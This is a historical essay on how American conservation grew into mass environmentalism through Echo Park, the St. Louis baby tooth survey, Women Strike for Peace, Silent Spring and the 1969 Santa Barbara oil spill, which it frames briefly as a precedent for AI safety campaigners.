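# Earth Day 1970 and how environmentalism grew beyond the conservation clubs

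## Who the conservationists were before the 1960s

On 22 April 1970, millions of Americans took part in the first Earth Day, a nationwide day of events about pollution and the state of the natural world. Bunk's *The Fate of Earth Day*, a review of the historian Adam Rome's book on the event, counts more than twelve thousand gatherings, many of them in schools and colleges. The organisers borrowed the format of the teach-in, a day or more of open lectures and debate on a campus, which opponents of the Vietnam War first used in 1965. Fifteen years before Earth Day, American conservationists were mostly hikers, hunters, anglers and a few wealthy patrons. How did this small group become part of a mass movement, and how much of that change did Earth Day cause?

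Who the conservationists were is a practical question for campaigners on artificial intelligence. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, organisations and campaigners who try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Members and donors of effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning, built much of the early field. They were a small and socially narrow group, and some of the campaigners now want a mass movement. Conservation looks like a precedent, but whether it is a good one depends partly on who the conservationists were and what they could already do without mass support.

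The conservation movement was the older American effort to protect wilderness, wildlife and natural resources, led by clubs, officials and private donors. Environmentalism is the broader cause that joined conservation to concerns about pollution, health and the quality of daily surroundings. A movement's base is the people it can draw on, and there are four ways to count it. Members have joined an organisation. Participants attend an event, whether or not they are members. Sympathisers tell a pollster that they share the concern, but need not do anything about it. Allied organisations lend their name or mailing list to a campaign, though they often work mainly on other issues. One count can rise without the others, so a claim that a movement "grew" may rest on only one of them.

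### The clubs and their members

The Sierra Club, a Californian mountaineering and hiking club founded in 1892, had about 4,000 members in the 1940s, according to Reference for Business' *The Sierra Club*. By 1950 it had 7,000. *Give Earth a Chance* (Rome, 2003) reports that membership doubled in the 1950s, doubled again between 1960 and 1965, and tripled between 1965 and 1970. Starting from 7,000, that makes roughly 14,000 members in 1960, 28,000 in 1965 and 84,000 in 1970, or about one American in 2,400. Historians disagree about what caused the growth.

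People joined largely for the outings. The Sierra Club (1967) described itself as a club for skiing, river running, mountaineering and hiking that took thousands of people on trips, and also as perhaps the most effective voice for conservation in the world. A volunteer board of fifteen men ran it and met four times a year. The club had long combined recreation with politics, but the balance had shifted toward protection. In 1951 the board replaced the aim of making the mountains accessible in the club's motto with the word "protect".

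Many Sierra Club members thought of it as a private social club, and they ran admissions accordingly. Applicants needed a sponsor, and under the older bylaws a committee of thirteen voted on each candidate. Two votes against were enough to reject an applicant. Between 1956 and 1959 the club relaxed its rules, requiring only one sponsor and no longer investigating applicants. The Los Angeles chapter seems to have been slower to change. According to the chapter's *Discrimination and Integration at the Angeles Chapter*, newcomers in 1959 still needed two sponsors and a committee review, and the chapter expected them to attend dinners at a downtown cafeteria where established members looked them over.

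Elizabeth Porter, a Black schoolteacher who had already hiked with the chapter, applied that year, and the membership committee turned her down. Her supporters appealed to the national board, which admitted her even though some chapter leaders had threatened to resign if it did. One of her sponsors, Nate Clark, was the club's national president. No written rule excluded anyone by race, but sponsorship had that effect because people tend to sponsor people they know. The chapter then had about 4,000 members, more than a quarter of the whole club on Rome's figures.

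The clubs also defined conservation narrowly. Ellen Griffith Spears, in an essay adapted from her book *Rethinking the American Environmental Movement post-1945* (2019), points to the Montgomery Improvement Association, which led the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955 and 1956. Its demands included sewers, paved streets and Black representation on the parks board. During the same months, conservationists were campaigning over a canyon in Utah and Colorado. People at the time would not have grouped the two campaigns together, and Spears argues that historians were slow to do so.

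Hunters and anglers had their own organisations, including the National Wildlife Federation and the Izaak Walton League, and many of them wanted plentiful game and fish more than untouched wilderness. *Summary of the Forest Recreation Symposium* (Palmer, Aldrich and colleagues, 1972) reprints a speech on this distinction that Philip Douglas, an official of the federation, gave at a forestry meeting in 1971. Douglas defined conservation as the wise use of renewable resources. He rejected preservation, which he took to mean keeping a place in its original state and denying it to most people. He gave the example of deer herds, where managers work out how many animals the range can feed and hunters shoot the surplus, which would otherwise starve. A Sierra Club hiker and a federation deer hunter could both oppose a dam while wanting different things from the valley behind it.

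The patrons gave the movement access more than numbers, so it could get a hearing without picketing. When Congress set up a commission to plan the nation's outdoor recreation for the next forty years, Laurance Rockefeller chaired it. SEAFWA's *ORRRC Looks at the Nation's Outdoor* describes a commission of eight members of Congress, split evenly between the parties, and six presidential appointees besides the chairman. An advisory council of twenty-five included conservation groups as well as mining, grazing, timber and oil interests.

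Just as the movement was changing, sociologists examined whether conservation was an elite cause. Harry, Gale and Hendee published "Conservation: An Upper-Middle Class Social Movement" in the *Journal of Leisure Research* in 1969, and Devall published a replication in the same journal in 1970. Hendee (1971) then asked, in *Membership in conservation groups and outdoor clubs*, how far the members represented other people. According to a short account of his findings by Palmer and colleagues, members tended to be urban and were well above average in education, income and occupation. Hendee also estimated that fewer than 1 percent of people who used the outdoors for recreation belonged to any such group.

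Paul Graves, who summed up the proceedings, used the 1 percent estimate to warn land managers against mistaking the clubs for the public. That argument deserves some suspicion. The meeting was co-sponsored by the Forest Service, one of the agencies the clubs lobbied. A low figure was also close to inevitable, because very few causes enrol a large share of the people who enjoy the thing they protect. The class profile is harder to dismiss, although Hendee contributed to two of the three papers.

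The members were upper-middle-class professionals with degrees and leisure time, but very few were extremely rich, so "elite" overstates their position. The clubs also recruited from people who were already better off than the country as a whole. Speakers at the same symposium reported that campers, too, tended to have higher incomes and more schooling than the average citizen. Graves himself acknowledged that the members' activism was typical of other socially active groups of the day, and a survey of almost any voluntary association would have found some of the same skew toward better-off people.

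The word fits hunters and anglers worst. According to Bunk, most active members of environmental groups around 1970 hunted or fished. Douglas put the number of Americans who fished each year at 60 million, close to three in ten. Fishing cannot have been limited to the rich if so many people did it, though the incomes of anglers in general don't show what organised anglers earned. These facts are hard to reconcile with Hendee's account of urban professionals. Perhaps some writers used "conservation group" to mean the Sierra Club and others used it to mean the local rod-and-gun club.

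### Echo Park

Conservationists won their best-known victory of the 1950s in a fight over a dam. After the Second World War the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the West, planned a series of dams on the upper Colorado River and its tributaries. One site, Echo Park, lay inside Dinosaur National Monument, on the border of Colorado and Utah. Four states wanted the project for electricity and irrigation, and above all to store their legal share of the river's water before faster-growing states downstream could claim it.

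According to the encyclopedia article *Echo Park Dam Controversy*, the first objection came from Newton Drury, director of the National Park Service, who questioned the dam within his own department in 1949. Interior Secretary Oscar Chapman approved it anyway in June 1950. A month later the historian Bernard DeVoto attacked the plan in the *Saturday Evening Post*. General Ulysses S. Grant III, a retired Army engineer, argued that the project cost too much and that the bureau had ignored excellent sites outside the monument. His critique persuaded Chapman to put the project on hold in late 1952, but the Eisenhower administration revived it a year later.

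By then the dam's opponents had organised. The Sierra Club hired David Brower, a longtime volunteer, as its executive director in November 1952, according to EBSCO's *Brower Becomes Executive Director of the Sierra Club*. The club joined the Wilderness Society, the National Parks Association, the Audubon Society and the Izaak Walton League in a national coalition. Utah Public Radio (2021) counts nine groups in it and says they had never before combined against a plan of this size; UAWCD, a water district, lists ten. Dozens of smaller groups supported them. So did the General Federation of Women's Clubs, whose main business was not wild rivers but which appears among the dam's opponents on a marker recorded by the Historical Marker Database.

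The coalition struggled with framing, or choosing which harm, victim and culprit to put first. The monument's name made people think of fossils, but the dam would not touch them, and when conservationists said so, they seemed to admit that it would do no harm. Hardly anyone had visited Echo Park, and the dam's supporters said the rapids were too dangerous to run anyway. The conservationists responded by presenting the dam as a threat to the whole national park system. A 1916 law required the government to keep parks and monuments unimpaired, and one dam inside a monument would make the next one easier to propose. This argument gave families who had been to Yellowstone but would never see Echo Park a reason to oppose the dam.

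Brower made two films about the canyons, and Howard Zahniser of the Wilderness Society screened one of them repeatedly in the halls of Congress. Brower arranged club float trips through the monument in 1953 and 1954 to show that people could run the rapids safely. He also enlisted the novelist Wallace Stegner to edit *This Is Dinosaur*, a book of essays that Knopf published in 1955. Two interior secretaries had defended the site by arguing that a reservoir in a deep, narrow canyon would lose little water to evaporation. Brower did the most damage at a congressional hearing in early 1954, when he charged that the bureau's engineers had forgotten to subtract a key figure. The bureau admitted the error three months later.

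In late 1955 lawmakers from the four states reluctantly took the Echo Park dam out of the bill. Eisenhower signed the rest in April 1956, with a clause that barred dams from every national park and monument. The same act authorised a dam at Glen Canyon, further down the Colorado. Brower had helped bring this about. Intermountain Histories' *Echo Park Dam and the Early Environmental Movement* notes that his evaporation figures also made Glen Canyon look like a suitable replacement. He tried at the last moment to turn the Sierra Club against the entire river project, but failed, and he regretted the trade for the rest of his life.

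Utah Public Radio credits a grassroots campaign with winning the fight, and the public outcry was real, but it was not the only cause. Grant's complaint about cost stopped the dam for a year before the coalition was at full strength. In Congress the conservationists found allies who opposed the whole river project for their own reasons. These were Californian lawmakers, and lawmakers from southern and midwestern states who feared that new farmland would add to crop surpluses. Most of this was an inside strategy, which means seeking change through experts, lobbying and access to officials, without mass participation. It is difficult to say whether the publicity, which made the dam embarrassing to defend, counted for more than the allies, who made the bill hard to pass with the dam in it.

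The victory did not turn conservation into a mass cause. Rome cites a count of magazine articles on environmental subjects that rose slightly from 1955 to 1957, which he attributes to Echo Park, then fell back to the level of the early 1950s. The Sierra Club ended the decade with about 14,000 members. The clearest gain was in allied organisations, whose support Zahniser immediately used in a campaign to create a national system of wilderness areas.

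### The liberal case for clean surroundings

The clubs had asked the government to protect particular places. In the same years, two Harvard professors who were not noted conservationists came to ask for much more. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith both wrote speeches for Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1952 and 1956, and later advised John F. Kennedy. They wanted to know what liberals could offer a country that had grown rich.

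Their answer, as Rome reconstructs it, had two steps. Schlesinger argued in 1956 that the New Deal of the 1930s had rightly concentrated on giving people a minimum of material security, and that with this largely achieved, liberals should turn to the quality of people's lives. Galbraith added in *The Affluent Society*, a best seller of 1958, that private business was very good at producing things people could buy individually, but the country was neglecting the things they could only have in common. His most famous passage follows a family in an air-conditioned car through littered, badly paved cities to a picnic of exquisitely packaged food beside a polluted stream. Clean air and clean water are what economists call public goods. A household cannot buy its own supply, however high its income, so it has to get them through taxes and laws or go without.

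Catherine Bauer Wurster, a housing expert who wrote for Eisenhower's commission on national goals, suggested why voters kept choosing a second television set over a park. A citizen can choose something in a shop and take it home, but he has no comparable say over smog or the layout of his city. So, she thought, he spends where he feels some power and votes down taxes for things that might have pleased him more.

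This argument mattered for the size of the conservationists' base because it changed who the victims were. Few Americans would ever float through Echo Park, but by the late 1950s Californians were living under smog, and thousands of homeowners in new suburbs had seen detergent foam come out of the kitchen tap. Because the argument started from abundance, however, it appealed most directly to families who were already comfortable. Eric Goldman, the historian who served as Lyndon Johnson's house intellectual, acknowledged this limit in 1964 when he said that material concerns were still pressing, above all for Black Americans.

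Democratic politicians took it up quickly. When *Life* magazine asked both presidential candidates in 1960 to define the national purpose, Kennedy mentioned polluted air and water and Richard Nixon did not. Gaylord Nelson, who would later propose Earth Day, centred his campaign for re-election as governor of Wisconsin that year on land and water conservation. Stewart Udall, Kennedy's interior secretary, spoke of a "new conservation" that would improve the quality of life, and in *The Quiet Crisis* (1963) he contrasted the country's wealth with its dirt, noise and shrinking open space. Rome treats these men as followers as well as leaders, which seems right, since the League of Women Voters had made water a national focus in 1956 and its local chapters were campaigning for sewage treatment before Galbraith's book came out.

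Persuading politicians was easier than drawing a crowd. In 1963 Nelson, by then a senator, persuaded Kennedy to make a conservation tour of eleven states in five days. According to Bunk, few people came, the press paid little attention, and Kennedy himself showed no great passion for the subject. Legislation still followed. Eisenhower had vetoed a clean-water bill in 1960, arguing that water pollution was a local matter. But Johnson, who set out his plans for a "Great Society" at the University of Michigan in May 1964, went on to sign almost three hundred conservation and beautification measures, including laws on air and water pollution. Two new federal agencies also began to study and publicise the problem years before Earth Day.

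## Fallout and pesticides: how pollution became a health issue

Kennedy's 1963 tour did little to draw public attention to conservation. By then families in St. Louis had been giving scientists their children's baby teeth for more than four years, and women across the country had demonstrated against bomb tests that contaminated milk. They were worried about what their children were swallowing, and few of them can have thought of this as conservation.

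### From bomb tests to baby teeth

Nuclear bombs exploded in the open air produce radioactive dust, or fallout, and by 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested dozens of them. Strontium-90, one ingredient of fallout, takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from around 1960, describes how it enters the body. The mushroom cloud carries it into the stratosphere, and rain and snow gradually bring it down. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so plants absorb both from the soil. Cows eat the plants and pass both into their milk, which supplied about half the strontium-90 in the human diet. Children then use the calcium, and the strontium with it, to build bones and teeth.

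The body slowly replaces the mineral in bone, but it does not replace the crown of a tooth. The strontium-90 in a finished crown stays there as a record of what the mother ate during pregnancy and what the baby drank afterwards. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, reported a simple relation:

C_T = K × C_D

Here C_T is the strontium-90 in the crown and C_D is the strontium-90 in cow's milk while the crown was forming, both per gram of calcium. K is a constant for each kind of tooth, and was 0.63 for the front teeth of bottle-fed children. If the level in milk doubled, so did the level in the tooth, so a scientist could calculate the level in the milk from the tooth alone.

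In an August 1958 article in *Nature*, Herman Kalckar, a biochemist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed a worldwide census of baby teeth. Government researchers had been looking for strontium-90 in the bones of dead people, which were hard to get. Baby teeth were easier to collect because every healthy child sheds twenty of them.

A group in St. Louis took up the proposal within months. A 1956 federal report had suggested that the region was a hot spot for fallout. In the spring of 1958 Edna Gellhorn, a former president of the local League of Women Voters, organised the meeting that founded the Committee for Nuclear Information. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, 93 of its 185 charter members were women. The members also included 36 doctors, nearly all of them men, and a dozen ministers and rabbis. Barry Commoner, a plant physiologist at Washington University, was among the founders.

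Commoner wanted scientists to explain their findings in ordinary language so that the public could take part in decisions about its own health. Egan's *Commoner, Barry (b. 1917)* calls this the science information movement. It was based on the idea that a physicist can estimate how much strontium-90 a test will add to milk, but has no special authority on whether a new weapon is worth it. The committee therefore published bulletins and sent out speakers, and the writer Virginia Brodine edited its journal for readers without scientific training. The committee never took an official position on testing, as the Becker Medical Library's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* points out, although many members openly opposed the tests.

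The committee was not entirely neutral, since it had chosen to look for a poison in children, and parents could draw the conclusion without help. But its neutral stance had practical uses. *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (The Appendix, 2014) describes how scientists who questioned the tests in the late 1950s risked being seen as Communist sympathisers. A group that only published measurements was harder to attack. Neutrality probably also made it easier to get federal money. The Public Health Service gave Washington University's dental school $197,454 to set up a laboratory for the teeth, and it might have hesitated if the school's partner had been campaigning against federal policy.

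Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the collection, and women volunteers ran it. They distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, so widely that the committee thought almost every household with children had heard of the survey. Scout troops, churches and dentists helped, and children's television programmes appealed to viewers. Each child who gave a tooth received a certificate and a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week in the spring of 1960, and the survey received 10,000 teeth in one month.

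By the end of the project, around 1970, the volunteers had collected about 300,000 teeth, or 320,000 according to Alvarez and Mangano (2022). The laboratory never used about 100,000 of them, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*. The total is therefore a better measure of how many families took part than of how much the scientists tested. The committee had started with fewer than two hundred members, but families could take part without joining, paying or holding any particular view of the bomb.

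Rosenthal's laboratory found that strontium-90 in the front teeth of St. Louis children rose sharply over about a decade of births. It averaged about 0.45 picocuries (a very small unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium in children born from 1952 to 1954, 2.79 in those born in 1957, and 10.6 in those born around the end of 1963, when the level in milk was near its peak. Among children born in 1957, those from East Texas and New Orleans had about a quarter more than those from St. Louis, though that figure rests on seven samples, while Californian children had about half as much as those from St. Louis.

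Popular accounts say strontium-90 levels rose thirtyfold, fiftyfold or a hundredfold. The figures probably differ largely because they use different starting years. Strontium-90 was nearly absent before 1950, so an early baseline gives a huge multiple. The multiple is also a poor guide to danger, since fifty times a tiny dose may still be small. The survey did not follow the donors' health. Rosenthal, writing after the collection had ended, said the biological effects of such levels, if any, were unknown. Researchers at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health are now following up the donors to find out.

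### Women Strike for Peace and the test ban

In August 1961 the Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing that had lasted almost three years, and the United States soon did the same. Dagmar Wilson, who thought the men running the peace organisations were too slow, called a small meeting at her home in Washington that September. On 1 November women in sixty cities went on strike from housework for a day and marched, lobbied officials and picketed nuclear installations. The usual figure of 50,000 strikers came from the organisers. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) acknowledges in a note that Amy Swerdlow, a member who later wrote the group's history, could not confirm it.

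Many of the women wanted to end the arms race, but they put milk first. Their slogan was "Pure Milk, Not Poison", and many marchers pushed baby carriages or carried photographs of children. They called for boycotts of fresh milk and explained how to cook with powdered milk. One campaign urged families to threaten to cancel their deliveries unless someone began to decontaminate the supply. Powdered milk gave only partial protection. In storage it loses its iodine-131, another product of the tests, within weeks, but it keeps nearly all its strontium-90. The boycotts and threats were politically shrewd, though, because they gave dairies a reason to care about bomb tests.

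In December 1962 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated supposed Communist influence, summoned fourteen of the leaders. Similar accusations had badly damaged other peace groups, so the women had avoided keeping membership lists that investigators could seize. Supporters brought their children to the hearing and handed roses to the witnesses. Blanche Posner, the first to testify, told the congressmen that mothers putting out breakfast saw strontium-90 and iodine-131 along with the cereal. Press coverage was sympathetic, and according to New Histories, the women won a rhetorical victory in the name of middle-class motherhood.

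The activists partly chose their image as ordinary housewives. More than 61 percent of them were housewives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Next Time, Listen to Mother*, but some had been union or peace activists in the 1930s and 1940s. They wore hats and white gloves to demonstrations. In 1962 a congressman could fairly safely call a peace campaigner a dupe of Moscow, but it was riskier when the campaigner was a mother who had her toddler with her.

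In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring, a Book that Changed the World* (Stoll, 2012) says the St. Louis baby tooth survey convinced Kennedy to negotiate, and The Appendix credits the St. Louis campaign with persuading him to sign.

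Some accounts of the baby tooth survey contain dates that do not fit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a study released in 1963 which found fifty times as much strontium-90 in the teeth of children born that year as in those of children born in 1950. But children begin to lose their baby teeth at about six, so nobody could have collected many teeth from children born in 1963 before the end of the decade. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the survey announced a thirtyfold rise since 1951 in its 1963 findings. Even that looks high for the teeth then available, since Rosenthal's averages rise only about sixfold between children born in 1952 to 1954 and those born in 1957. The announcement may also have drawn on milk readings or projections. The encyclopedia adds that the survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's earlier halt in testing, but that cannot be right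 if the halt began in late 1958, because the survey only started that December.

The evidence for public pressure in general is better. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later said that Women Strike for Peace, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy and the chemist Linus Pauling deserved the credit for persuading the president, not government arms-control officials. Wiesner was in a position to know, but this is one man's recollection, and Robinson, who reports it, once worked with the women's group. Kennedy also had other reasons. He had promised on taking office to end testing, and in October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis had brought him close to nuclear war.

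Kennedy's defense of a test ban shows the health argument most plainly. CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth* (2022) quotes him speaking of children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones and leukemia in their blood. The tooth survey had helped make that fear familiar, although it had measured neither disease. The treaty addressed the health complaint by making milk cleaner, but it did not end the arms race, as the women who marched had wanted. The nuclear powers could still test underground, and Alvarez and Mangano concede that the nuclear buildup did not slow.

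### *Silent Spring*

Rachel Carson was a biologist in the federal wildlife service before her books about the sea made her the most popular nature writer of the 1950s. The *New Yorker* began printing excerpts from *Silent Spring* in June 1962. The book came out that September and stayed on the best-seller list for thirty-one months.

Carson argued that farmers and government agencies were poisoning whole landscapes to kill a few kinds of insect. DDT and related pesticides break down slowly and collect in body fat, so an animal that eats many contaminated animals can build up a larger dose than any of them carried. In one of her cases, crews sprayed elms with DDT to kill the beetles that spread a tree disease. Earthworms ate the fallen leaves, robins ate the earthworms, and the robins died. Insects that survived spraying bred resistant offspring, which led people to spray more. Carson wanted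 people to use far less pesticide and to try biological methods. Even *Reading Rachel Carson*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, acknowledges that she did not ask for an end to chemical control.

Pesticides passed from leaf to worm to robin much as fallout passed from grass to cow to child, and Carson openly compared the two. The first pollutant she names in *Silent Spring* is strontium-90. She also recalled the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat whose radioman died after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb covered the boat in 1954. Readers already knew that one invisible substance could travel through the food supply, so they could easily imagine another doing the same. Two other scares had prepared them. In 1959 a federal official announced just before Thanksgiving that a weed killer had contaminated some of the cranberry crop, and in 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide,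 a drug for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects abroad. Cronon's *The Fallout of Silent Spring* contrasts the resulting suspicion of experts with the trust that earlier conservationists had taken for granted.

The comparison between fallout and pesticides explains why people listened to Carson, but it doesn't prove that she was right. Evidence that strontium-90 is dangerous doesn't show that DDT is. Farmers could also point out that pesticides protected crops, whereas fallout had no such benefit.

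The chemical industry began attacking the book before it appeared. Velsicol, which made the pesticide chlordane, wrote to Carson's publisher threatening to sue for libel. The manufacturers' trade association spent $25,000 on advertisements, pamphlets and letters to editors that presented its products as safe and necessary. Robert White-Stevens, speaking for the industry on CBS television in April 1963, warned that following Carson's teachings would return mankind to the Dark Ages. Others accused her of hysteria and of Communist sympathies. She was being treated for breast cancer, which she hid from the public, and she died in April 1964.

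Kennedy had asked his science advisers to look into Carson's claims after he saw the magazine excerpts. The report by the President's Science Advisory Committee, *Use of Pesticides*, came out on 15 May 1963. According to the Harvard Crimson, the panel of nine scientists, including James Watson, fully acknowledged the benefits of pesticides but thought that current use needlessly endangered public health. They found gaps in federal control. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, checked for residues only in food that crossed state lines. Kennedy published the report with a statement that he had already asked the agencies to carry out its recommendations, including proposals for new laws.

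Carson and the press took the report as a vindication. It did vindicate her main point, that officials were allowing people to spread poisons without adequate checks, and the panel acknowledged that the public had been generally unaware of the dangers before her book. The panel's nine scientists agreed that pesticides needed better control, but that did not mean they endorsed everything she wrote.

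Some of the criticism of Carson was fair. She left out the benefits of pesticides, and her defenders replied that the industry's advertising had already covered them. That was a reasonable answer to the industry but a weaker one for readers who had to decide how much spraying to allow. The National Research Council's *Report of Committee on Persistent Pesticides* (1969) still predicted that some chemicals would have a place in pest control for many years. The New Atlantis notes that Carson did no original research. She did not claim to, and the scattered technical reports she assembled had reached few people outside the field. Her evidence was also stronger on wildlife than on people. Observers could count dead robins soon after a spraying, but human cancers take years to appear and have many possible causes. Stoll maintains that her critics could never name a specific error, which is a strong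 claim for any book of that length.

In *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring*, Garb makes the opposite complaint, that Carson played down the politics of her own story. He notes that she describes one suspected carcinogen at length as "the chemical" and "the product" without giving its trade name, Aramite. This caution may have helped her reach people who would have stopped reading an attack on big business.

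### Mothers against smog and sewage

Women's clubs were often the first to put *Silent Spring* to political use. The General Federation of Women's Clubs, which had also opposed the Echo Park dam, joined the Garden Club of America, the American Association of University Women and the National Council of Women in promoting the book. According to Rome, members turned it into pamphlets, wrote to newspapers and lobbied politicians. Carson cultivated these supporters because she expected women to share her concerns sooner than men.

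Women were already doing much of the local work on pollution. In Idaho Falls, Idaho, members of the League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan civic organisation, wanted a sewage treatment plant. They attached flyers about dirty drinking water to every restaurant menu in town and persuaded milkmen to deliver leaflets. They also put up road signs reading "It's a shocker!" that directed people to the outlet where sewage entered the Snake River. In New York, Hazel Henderson handed out leaflets about smog to other mothers while walking her baby in the park. Her group, Citizens for Clean Air, soon had more than twenty thousand members, more than the Sierra Club had in 1960. About three-quarters of the group's members were women. Marion Stoddart's committee to clean up the Nashua River helped pass the Massachusetts Clean Water Act in 1966. Lady Bird Johnson, the president's wife, campaigned against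 billboards and roadside junk, and her efforts led to the Highway Beautification Act of 1965.

Many of these women lived in new suburbs, where builders had put up houses faster than sewers. Septic tanks failed, and bulldozers cleared the woods where children played. Society expected women to look after the home and the family's health, so a mother who complained about the tap water was acting within that role. *Good Housekeeping* called cleaning the rivers the nation's biggest housekeeping chore. Unlike a factory owner at a hearing, a mother also had no obvious financial interest in the outcome.

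The same role made it easy for officials to dismiss women. When a group of Californian housewives objected to a highway in 1966, a project engineer told one of them to get back in her kitchen and let him build his road. Michelle Madoff, who campaigned against smog in Pittsburgh, knew men would dismiss her as hysterical when she testified. Women like her responded by learning the science. Madoff later won a seat on the city council. Sylvia Troy, a doctor's wife with little previous interest in politics, led a campaign to save the Indiana dunes for more than a decade.

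Speaking as a mother could also make pollution seem like only a household problem. In her guide to pollution, Betty Ann Ottinger, a congressman's wife, told women that their main weapon was control of the family's spending. Readers could act on this advice the same day, but changing detergents could not replace building sewage plants.

Some mothers had much more chance to speak than others. Rome describes the local activists as overwhelmingly white, well educated and mostly married to professional or white-collar men. Women Strike for Peace was similar, although Coretta Scott King took part and the group declared itself open to women of all races and political views. Women with paid jobs could rarely attend weekday hearings. Farm workers, who handled the sprays, had to mount their own campaigns against pesticides. The health argument applied to nearly everyone, but the women who made it came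 largely from the comfortable families Galbraith had written about.

The health argument reached far beyond the conservation clubs. Only families who cared about wild rivers would have minded losing Echo Park, but any family with a baby had reason to worry about strontium-90 from fallout in milk. Doctors, dentists and mothers could speak about that with more authority than mountaineers. The government could protect a canyon by drawing a boundary around it, but that would not keep fallout off a pasture, and a household could do little alone. People who accepted the health argument therefore tended to ask for rules on whoever was producing the poison.

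Before 1962, federal law mainly required that a pesticide work and that its seller describe it honestly. After *Silent Spring*, Congress required labels to cover safety too, but DDT stayed on the market for another decade. Alliances changed more quickly than the law, and by the end of the 1960s the League of Women Voters had brought almost forty labour, municipal and conservation groups into a single campaign for clean water.

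## The Santa Barbara oil spill and the use of visible accidents

Anyone in Santa Barbara, California, could see the oil that came ashore in the winter of 1969, whereas parents in St. Louis had needed a laboratory to find out how much strontium-90 was in their children's teeth. The League of Women Voters and groups like Citizens for Clean Air had already been campaigning against pollution for years, so the spill can't quite have been a founding moment of the modern environmental movement, though *A Field Guide to Oil in Santa Barbara* notes that people often call it one. The spill gave the movement a spectacular accident with a company to blame for it.

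### The blowout

On 28 January 1969, a Union Oil crew was changing drill bits on Platform A, about five and a half miles offshore, when oil, gas and drilling mud shot up the well. According to Michigan Public (2019), the crew capped the well, but the trapped pressure broke open the soft sandstone of the seabed in five places. More steel casing in the well might have prevented this. Federal rules required the casing to reach at least 300 feet below the ocean floor, but the government had given Union Oil a waiver to stop at 239 feet. UC Santa Barbara's *1969 Oil Spill* notes that California's rules were stricter, but they did not apply because the platform stood beyond the three miles of water that the state controlled.

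Most accounts put the spill at 80,000 to 100,000 barrels, or about 3.4 to 4.2 million gallons, which made it the largest in American history up to then. They differ on how long the oil took to escape. The *Field Guide* gives ten days. NOAA's *Santa Barbara Well blowout; Santa Barbara, California* says that workers plugged the well with heavy mud on 7 February but oil kept rising from the seabed, and it gives a total of 100,000 barrels up to December.

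People watching the evening news saw birds and sea lions covered in oil, according to the history blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. Harvey Molotch, a sociologist who was teaching at the local university at the time of the spill, told Scientific American's *Gulf Spillover* in 2010 that nearly everyone in the city could see the slick without television, because the city is built almost like an amphitheatre facing the sea.

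Residents founded Get Oil Out within days of the spill. Bud Bottoms, a founder, urged people to drive less, burn their oil-company credit cards and boycott the filling stations of companies that drilled offshore. Volunteers also helped collect 100,000 signatures against offshore drilling. Santa Barbara had about 73,000 inhabitants in the mid-1970s, so many signers must have lived elsewhere. Signing required much less of them than joining a club would have.

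The Texas Observer (1975) reported that Santa Barbara, which writers often describe as a rich Republican town, was not wealthy by Californian standards and that about a quarter of its people were Mexican-American. But Molotch remembered a good number of very affluent residents with connections to the country's centres of power. Opposition to oil crossed party lines. Years before the spill, Jack Rickard, a Republican mayor, had persuaded the state to ban oil development along 16 miles of the coast. The Santa Barbara Independent explains that leaders of both parties had already chosen to base the city's economy on the university and corporate think tanks. They could oppose the oil companies because few of them depended on drilling for a living.

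### How residents lost trust in officials and experts

Two years before the blowout, Interior Secretary Stewart Udall, who had advocated a "new conservation", told Santa Barbara that it had nothing to fear from drilling, according to Pacific Standard's *‘The Ocean Is Boiling’*. Local officials tried and failed to stop the federal government from leasing the seabed in 1968. Hudson (2018), in *Events, dear boy, events*, quotes an internal memo from Udall's department explaining why it avoided public hearings: "We preferred not to stir up the natives any more than possible."

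The memo comes from *Oil in Santa Barbara and Power in America* (Molotch, 1970), which follows residents as they discovered how little their connections helped them. They held rallies, lobbied and went to court, but mostly lost. Molotch argued that the experience pushed some of them toward radical politics. During a court hearing, a well-to-do widow whispered to him that she now understood why students threw things.

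People disputed both the size of the spill and the number of animals it killed. *The People of Santa Barbara*, by femalefaust, reprints passages from 1969 that appear to be Molotch's. Staff at General Research Corporation, a local firm with experience in marine technology, estimated that at least ten times as much oil was escaping as the Interior Department said. The department would not change its figure or explain how it had reached it. Government and oil-company spokesmen counted only the birds that died at two bird-cleaning centres, which left out those that died at sea. When observers reported dead sea lion pups on one of the Channel Islands, the industry's defenders said the animals were asleep. Later totals for dead birds vary widely. Get Oil Out! gives more than 3,600, and The Daily Nexus' *’69 Oil Spill Leaves Mark on SB Environmentalism* gives more than 10,000.

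President Nixon inspected the beaches in March. The Interior Department had him land on a newly cleaned one while thick oil still covered much of the county's shore, and the Secret Service kept several hundred demonstrators out of his sight and hearing. Molotch called this a pseudo-event, an occasion staged to have the effects of a real one. He also described the opposite, a "creeping event", which is real but happens too gradually for anyone to react. Officials reopening an oilfield one well at a time would be an example.

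Molotch lived in the town and sided with it, and his story about the widow is a single anecdote. He did not survey residents before and after the spill, so his article can't show how many of them lost trust or for how long. He does show convincingly why they might have lost it. The residents had their own engineers who could check the official figures, which most towns would not have had.

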